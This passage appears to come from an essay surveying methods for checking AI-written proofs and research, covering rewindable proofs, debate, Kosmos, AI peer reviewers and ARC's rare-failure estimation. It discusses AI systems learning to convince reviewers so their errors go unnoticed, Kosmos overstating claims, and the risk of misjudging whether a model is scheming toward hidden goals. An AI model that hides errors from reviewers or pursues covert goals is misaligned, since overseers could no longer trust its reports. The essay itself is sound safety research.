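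Li and colleagues also prove that one cannot do much better. A checker that can learn about human judgement only by asking for it needs at least (1 − 2*δ*) × *ρ*ᵈ judgements to give the right verdict with probability 1 − *δ*. This is true even if an honest critic helps and the checker can see the argument's whole structure.

### Rewinding a single model

Guan and colleagues (October 2026) do without the second model. A checker that controls the computer on which a model runs can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model then has no record of the first question, so it can't adapt its later answers to fit its earlier ones. A rewindable interactive proof uses this as follows:

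1. The model carries out the whole computation, including what it claims the human judge would say at each point, and encodes the record with an error-correcting code.
2. The checker reads a few places in the encoded record to test whether the result follows from the claimed judgements. Before each question, it restores the model to its state at the end of step 1.
3. The checker picks some of the claimed judgements at random and asks the real judge about them.

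Step 2 uses the same idea as a probabilistically checkable proof, which works here because this part of the computation is formal once the judgements are written down. Step 3 is plain sampling and relies on robustness. If the computation is *ε*-robust, its result can be wrong only if more than a share *ε* of the claimed judgements are wrong. The checker samples ln(6)/*ε* of them, rounded up, which is 36 for *ε* = 5 percent. If the result is wrong, the chance that all 36 sampled judgements are right is at most 0.95³⁶ ≈ 16 percent.

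The main theorem gives the cost of one run for a computation of *S* basic operations:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| False acceptance | at most 1/3 |
| Human judgements | proportional to 1/*ε* |
| Checker's time | nearly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/*ε* |
| Model's time | proportional to *S* plus the input and output, with a small addition for 1/*ε* |
| Rounds | proportional to the logarithm of the computation's size |

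The checker must also read the description of the computation once, but it can reuse that work for other inputs. Ten runs lower the false-acceptance rate to 1 in 59,049 and take 360 judgements at *ε* = 5 percent. These limits hold even for a model with unlimited computing power, but they fail if the model can store information for later use somewhere the checker doesn't restore.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In place of a human judge, they used a small classifier that is given only six of an image's nonzero pixels and identifies the digit correctly 59 percent of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six nonzero pixels from the same image and accepts a digit if more than half of the answers are that digit. Usually, about 31 percent of the answers had to change to reverse the result.

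| Views | Judgements the checker needed | Checker's time | Model's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.2 | 61 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

All figures are medians, and times are multiples of the time direct calculation takes. The false-acceptance rate was below one in a trillion throughout. The number of judgements hardly changed while the number of views grew by a factor of 262,144, as the theory predicts. Direct calculation was unusually fast here because it only looked up stored answers, so with a slow judge the checker would save time even on much smaller computations.

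But the experiment doesn't show that the protocol is needed for a task like this. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a checker could estimate the majority without the model by looking at about as many random views itself. They had also selected 50 images for which the result was robust. The protocol is meant for computations that process the judgements further or choose later questions based on earlier answers, and this computation did neither.

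### When one false lemma is fatal

An ordinary mathematical proof fails both the robustness and the stability condition about as badly as possible. If a theorem depends on all 10,000 steps of a proof, one bad step invalidates the proof, so it is robust only for *ε* below 1 in 10,000. The sampling formula for rewindable proofs then gives about 17,900 judgements, more than the number of steps, so the protocol checks every step.

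Randomized debate does no better. Suppose the proof is divided into ten parts, and each part into ten again, until single steps remain after four rounds. Every part is necessary, so *ρ* is 10, and one debate catches a lone bad step with probability 1/10⁴, the same as picking one step at random. By the lower bound, a checker that is right 99 percent of the time needs at least 9,800 judgements.

If the debate tolerates a *ρ* of at most 4, the writer of such a proof loses in the first round even if the proof is correct, because its ten necessary parts make it too sensitive. The rewindable protocol errs in the other direction because it does not test for robustness. If the checker wrongly assumes that the proof is 5 percent robust, its 36 samples will find a single bad step only 0.36 percent of the time, so it will almost always accept the flawed proof.

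Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy can make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This makes individual judgements more reliable but barely helps with a long proof. If five judges check each step of a 10,000-step proof, three wrong judgements about the same step, or 0.006 percent of the 50,000 judgements, can still reverse the verdict.

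Several independent proofs of the same theorem would be safer than one, because all of them would have to fail. But with *k* proofs of *L* steps each, one error in each proof can invalidate them all. That is *k* errors in *kL* steps, or 1/*L* of the total, so adding more proofs does not raise the share of wrong steps the argument can survive. To survive errors in any 5 percent of the steps, each proof would have to be shorter than 20 steps.

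Errors in real mathematical proofs often do less damage than these conditions suggest. The published proof of the classification of finite simple groups contained errors that mathematicians were able to repair, but they learned that the errors were repairable by doing the repairs. Checking a few places can't show in advance whether the errors it missed can also be repaired.

If a critic can find the bad step, the lower bound doesn't apply, because the critic reads the argument and the human judges only one step. Using a critic this way is probably the most practical use of debate for proofs, and it is close to what OSVerify does. Its success depends on the critic's recall. GPT-6 Astra's results on MathErrataBench suggest that a strong model may already be a useful critic, although a single missed error can still invalidate the argument.

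Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for all mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the claims that rest on evidence and judgement. This removes the most fragile parts from the debate, but what remains still has to be stable. If a conclusion depends on a Lean-checked theorem and one decisive experiment, an error in the experiment is enough to overturn the conclusion.

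## Scientific arguments that rest on data, citations and judgement

Most scientific arguments mix calculations and measurements with other people's findings and the writer's own interpretation. No single method can check all of these, so it helps to sort claims by what could show they are wrong.

Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research question, works for up to 12 hours and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a published paper. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a run on chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice. Cooling had protected such mice from brain injury, and Kosmos had to suggest why. It suggested that cold brains save energy by recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. The claims below come from this run, except the algebra and the prediction, which are invented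 to complete the set.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | A rise of 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale is roughly a doubling | Computer algebra or Lean |
| Number | Cooling affected nucleotides more than any other group of chemicals in this dataset | Rerunning the code |
| Citation | Earlier papers found that recycling nucleotides saves energy in the cold | Opening the papers |
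| Prediction | Cooling protects mice less if a drug blocks the recycling | An experiment |
| Synthesis | Recycling helps to explain why cooling protects the brain | Judgement |

Kosmos also claimed to have ruled out that the brains were making more new nucleotides, because the amounts of raw material and product were not strongly correlated. Rerunning the code would reproduce the weak correlations, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data show how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and that ruling out new production would take measurements over time.

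No mechanical check catches this sort of mistake, because the code and the numbers are both right. Mechanical checks also cannot determine whether a correlation reflects a cause, whether the experiment had the right controls or whether the result matters. Lean could verify a derivation from the measurements to the conclusion, but only if someone first stated as a premise that these measurements are enough to settle the question, which is the claim in dispute.

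### How often Kosmos was right

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists repeated the analyses or searched the literature without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The statement counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Statements | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
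| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

There were only 19 synthesis statements, so their true accuracy could be from about 35 to 80 percent, though the gap between synthesis and the other two kinds is probably real. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The evaluators also found that it makes claims that are too strong.

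Each discovery in a Kosmos report involves about 25 claims, so at this accuracy about five of them would be wrong. Where these errors occur matters more than how many there are, because synthesis usually comes at the end of the dependency graph, along with the conclusion. A mistake there invalidates few other claims, but it may be in the conclusion itself. Checking every number and citation would cover only the more reliable parts of the report and leave the synthesis unchecked.

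Kosmos dates from November 2025, and newer systems may do better. Kosmos's citations make each claim easier to trace, but Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that reliably judges whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

### Errors planted in real papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how well AI systems find errors that can be judged objectively. They took 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 on machine learning, none longer than 20 pages, and planted 357 errors in them. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies with up to four errors each. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or more general problems such as contradictions between sections, and ranged from subtle to blatant.

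One altered abstract mentioned 140 dwarf galaxies, but the paper analysed 14. Another paper described a 200-fold speedup "from about 13 hours to 6 minutes", where the second figure should have been 4 minutes. In a third, the researchers turned a cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower limit.

They tested 12 reviewers, including Skepthical, a system they had built themselves. It has separate modules for different kinds of claim:

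- For citations, it selects up to ten important statements that rely on other papers, downloads those papers and asks a model whether they support the statements. It then does the same for up to three more statements that look suspicious.
- For mathematics, models turn the main equations into code. A computer algebra program tests whether the two sides agree, and another program checks the units.
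- For numbers, two models separately extract figures that ought to be consistent, such as the entries and total of a table. Ordinary code does the arithmetic on those that both models extracted.
- For everything else, several models read the whole paper and write reviews.

These are the shares of planted errors that five of the reviewers found. All columns except the last are for astrophysics.

| Reviewer | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Citations | All four | Citations, machine learning |
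|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 80% | 74% | 67% | 22% | 60% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 80% | 76% | 73% | 18% | 61% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 79% | 55% | 58% | 21% | 53% | 58% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 91% | 71% | 56% | 27% | 61% | 60% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 74% | 82% | 47% | 71% | 53% |

Citation errors in astrophysics were by far the hardest to detect. The ten reviewers that found more than a handful of errors caught, on average, 9 percent of subtle citation errors and 24 percent of blatant ones, such as reversing a source's conclusion or citing it for an unrelated topic. They caught 54 percent of subtle numerical errors and 72 percent of blatant ones.

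A panel of models decided which errors each review had found. A human repeated this work for one paper and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the human rejected, so the true detection rates may be slightly lower.

### What the tools added

In this test, Claude Code was Claude Opus 4.7 with the ability to run programs and download papers. With the detailed prompt, these tools raised its detection rate for numerical errors in astrophysics by 12 percentage points and for mathematical errors by 16. They made no clear difference on the machine learning papers, which contained fewer equations. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts and did worse than the same model without tools.

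It also never downloaded a cited paper, even with the detailed prompt. Skepthical always downloads cited papers, which probably explains its lead on citations in astrophysics. It had no lead in machine learning, where the models seem able to recognize many false citations from memory.

But Skepthical's specialized checks made fewer of its detections than one might expect. In astrophysics, the mathematics module identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found, and the models that read the whole paper found most of the rest. The numbers module identified 27 of 36 numerical errors, and the citations module identified 11 of 21 citation errors. When these two modules missed an error, it was usually because no model had selected the affected claim for checking.

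The mechanical checks also cover less than their names suggest. Skepthical's arithmetic check tests whether a paper's numbers agree with each other, but it doesn't rerun the analysis that produced them. If a coding mistake doubled a result and the paper reported the wrong value consistently, the paper would still pass. Similarly, computer algebra can confirm every step of a derivation that starts from the wrong equation, so Skepthical uses a model to compare starting equations with their standard form.

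Skepthical raised few false alarms. On the clean copies, the adjudicators judged 3 percent of its objections in astrophysics and 4 percent in machine learning to be clearly wrong. GPT-5.5, given a short prompt that only listed the four kinds of error, found almost as many of the planted errors in astrophysics (69 percent, compared with 71 percent for Skepthical), but 17 percent of its objections to clean copies were wrong. Most of the extra false alarms concerned mathematics.

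This comparison may be biased in Skepthical's favour, because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false. If the module wrongly accepts an equation, it would count another reviewer's correct objection to that equation as a false alarm. The models that judged the general objections also agreed only moderately with each other, and the percentages exclude objections that the adjudicators considered ambiguous.

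The different methods complement each other. In astrophysics, whether Skepthical found a citation or numerical error was nearly independent of whether Claude Code found it, so together they would have found about 60 percent of the citation errors and 98 percent of the numerical ones. Newer models have come out since this test, so current systems may find more. But none of the planted errors involved inadequate experimental controls or unsound interpretation.

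### A lemma that both models believe

Economic theory has theorems and proofs, but economists don't yet routinely formalize them. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) tried other ways to check machine-written theory on one problem, designing incentives to stop students from picking easy courses and instructors from inflating grades. Claude Opus 4.8 first worked alone. In a second run, GPT-5.5 tried to refute Claude's claims, simulations tested some of them, and Koren decided which objections were genuine. A third run used a team of agents with a reviewer that could reject their results.

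The second run exposed three false claims by Claude. One was that a certain grade adjustment removes the advantage of easy courses in every case, when it does so only on average. Another was that the payments to instructors could be made to add up to zero, which is impossible. In the third run, the reviewer rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grades because an instructor who always reported the same grade would have scored better than an honest one. The proof Claude wrote alone looked the most finished, but nothing had checked it.

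Koren warns that a false lemma would go undetected if both models accepted it. If GPT-5.5 had also accepted the claim that the adjustment works in every case, it could have checked every later step and found no mistake. A simulation that reported only averages would not have revealed the error either, because the claim is true on average.

Two of the three runs derived the same unusual formula in different ways. This is some evidence that the formula is right, but both runs used Claude Opus 4.8, so both may contain the same mistake. Koren suggests repeating the derivation with a different model.

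This single case shows that a second model can catch real errors, but not how often it does. Koren presents the resulting mathematics as unverified. Even a correct proof would not establish whether the assumptions describe real students and instructors, and Koren thinks these methods cannot assess the economic significance of the results.

### How careful research could give a misleading answer

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine a case where a mistaken synthesis could be disastrous. Some researchers hope to use AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help to estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the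 agents is trying to deceive anyone:

1. Developers can't safely test the real question by giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding what this evidence implies is a task without clear criteria, and human judgement on it is systematically flawed.
3. Agents that learn from human judgement will repeat its mistakes. Training also rewards them for convincing reviewers, so the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers miss.
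4. The findings share assumptions and methods, so many of them can be wrong for the same reason. Someone who combines them as if they were independent will be too confident.
5. In most fields, later research corrects such errors. Here, an overconfident estimate could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

If this is right, agents have to be good at these judgements from the start, and human approval is not enough to train them.

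Premise 3 is plausible, since models trained against weakened checkers behaved in this way. But a higher *share* of hidden errors is not the same as more hidden errors. Suppose that reviewers find 90 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones:

| Errors per paper | Obvious | Subtle | Found by reviewers | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 2 | 74% | 2.6 |
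| Training removes most obvious errors | 1 | 2 | 37% | 1.9 |
| Training also adds subtle errors | 1 | 4 | 26% | 3.7 |

In the second row, the reviewers' recall has halved but the papers are better. The papers get worse only if training also creates enough new errors of the kind that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Agents may make mistakes that no human would, or use arguments that people cannot follow, and reviewers may have to hurry through a large volume of work. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

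### Five results that share an assumption

Premise 4 can hold even if no finding contains a mistake in its own reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail at once.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a small example. Suppose that a hypothesis has a 50 percent chance of being true before anyone tests it. If a study's main assumption holds, the study supports a true hypothesis 90 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time. There is a 10 percent chance that the assumption fails, and the study then supports the hypothesis whether or not it is true. If *n* studies share one assumption, the chances that all of them support the hypothesis are

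P(all support it, if it is true) = 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.1

P(all support it, if it is false) = 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.1

Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the probability that the hypothesis is true once all *n* studies support it:

| Studies, all in support | Each has its own assumption | All share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 86% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 81% |

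Five studies that agree but share an assumption provide little more evidence than one. If the studies conclude that a system is safe, someone who treats them as independent will estimate the risk that it is unsafe at about 1 in 2,500, when it is about 1 in 7.

Ten agreeing studies provide slightly less evidence than one, because if the assumption held, at least one of the ten would probably have disagreed by chance. Perfect agreement is therefore a sign that the assumption has failed.

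A sixth supporting study that rests on a separate assumption would raise the probability from 86 to 97 percent, more than any number of further studies that share the original assumption could. Testing the shared assumption directly would be better still. If it held, the original five studies would raise the probability above 99.99 percent.

Kosmos, for example, claimed that certain proteins decline faster after a particular point in the progression of Alzheimer's disease. Mitchener and colleagues gave this claim to Kosmos's data-analysis agent and had the agent test it five times on the same data. All five runs supported the claim, but a flaw in the data, or a mistake that the agent always makes, would have affected every run. The researchers also checked the claim against a separate public dataset, which is a much better test.

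In practice, it is hard to know which assumptions the findings share. Comparing the findings in pairs may not be enough. If two people each flip a fair coin and a third reports whether the results match, any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together those two determine the third. Shared assumptions can also come from the reviewers, or from agents trained on the same data.

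Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods for supervising AI systems don't handle correlations between claims well. In prover-estimator debate, a model estimates the probability that several claims are all true, but the method needs these estimates to be accurate. One of their suggestions is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new results that carry most of its information. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these results, and its accuracy would show how much information they kept. People could then read the new results carefully, with fewer correlations to work out. But an assumption behind the whole body of research could carry over into them, because the second agent only has to predict the conclusions, whether or not they are true.

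### Can people judge ordinary research?

A year earlier, Carlsmith made a more optimistic case in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith distinguishes research that improves a number, such as a model's score on a test, from ordinary empirical science and from conceptual research. In empirical science, people can test an interpretation by making further predictions and running more experiments, and they have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, and disagreements persist.

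Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, so people should be able to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem of evaluating research in other fields, since they want AI systems to do reliable work there. Once agents can do empirical work as well as top experts, they can run many experiments to find out which methods work best for checking research, including conceptual research.

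This is a good answer to the claim that people cannot judge machine-written research at all, but a weaker one to premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith agrees that an overall assessment of safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, but doubts that the first expert-level agents will require major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think an undetected mistake when combining the evidence could be catastrophic. They therefore disagree with Carlsmith mostly about whether people can do this well enough without the chance to learn from a serious failure.

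In most sciences, readers get a chance to correct their estimates. For example, Kosmos generated the hypothesis that ageing neurons in one part of the brain lose proteins that normally keep immune cells from attacking them. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's data, but the changes were smaller. A reader who had overestimated the effect could lower the estimate, and nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime.

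### Explanations that nobody has to read

People might have to judge less if a program could score explanations. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a plan to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic without waiting for examples. Testing alone is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, so ARC wants a program that calculates the rate from the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a description of the inputs it will receive.

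The program must not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The ARC researcher illustrates this by estimating an average score for the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have a total score of 40, ordinary sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the guess that the scores are unrelated and average zero, so the 1,000 known scores don't change its estimate of zero for the others. Its estimate of the overall average is therefore 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

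Such guesses can be wrong, and an explanation can correct them. For example, a network might fail only when two internal signals are on together, with each signal on for one input in 1,000. An estimator that treats the signals as independent will predict one failure in a million inputs. Given the explanation that training has linked the signals so that they always come on together, it will predict one in 1,000. If tests confirm the higher rate, the explanation has improved the estimate, and a program can score the improvement without anyone reading or understanding the explanation.

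If a failure is too rare to observe, its estimated rate can't be compared with a measured one. Confidence in the estimate would have to come from the method's success on other questions and from the reasons for thinking it works. A good score would then be evidence about one quantity, for one network and one range of inputs. It would not be a proof, because the estimator relies on guesses that certain things are unrelated. The explanation might also omit another link between signals that matters only in rare cases.

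The score also can't determine what should count as catastrophic. ARC's plan needs a mathematical definition of good and bad behaviour, and the ARC researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. People would have to check that the definition matches what they mean, as they do with a formal statement in Lean. The range of inputs is another premise, and it has to come from data about how people use the system.

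So far, ARC has a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does, on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that random weights lack. ARC hopes to record this structure as it appears during training, since it could in principle be impossible to find in the finished network by any practical analysis. But the ARC researcher says the group doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate. ARC would also like to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet stated that goal as a precise mathematical conjecture.
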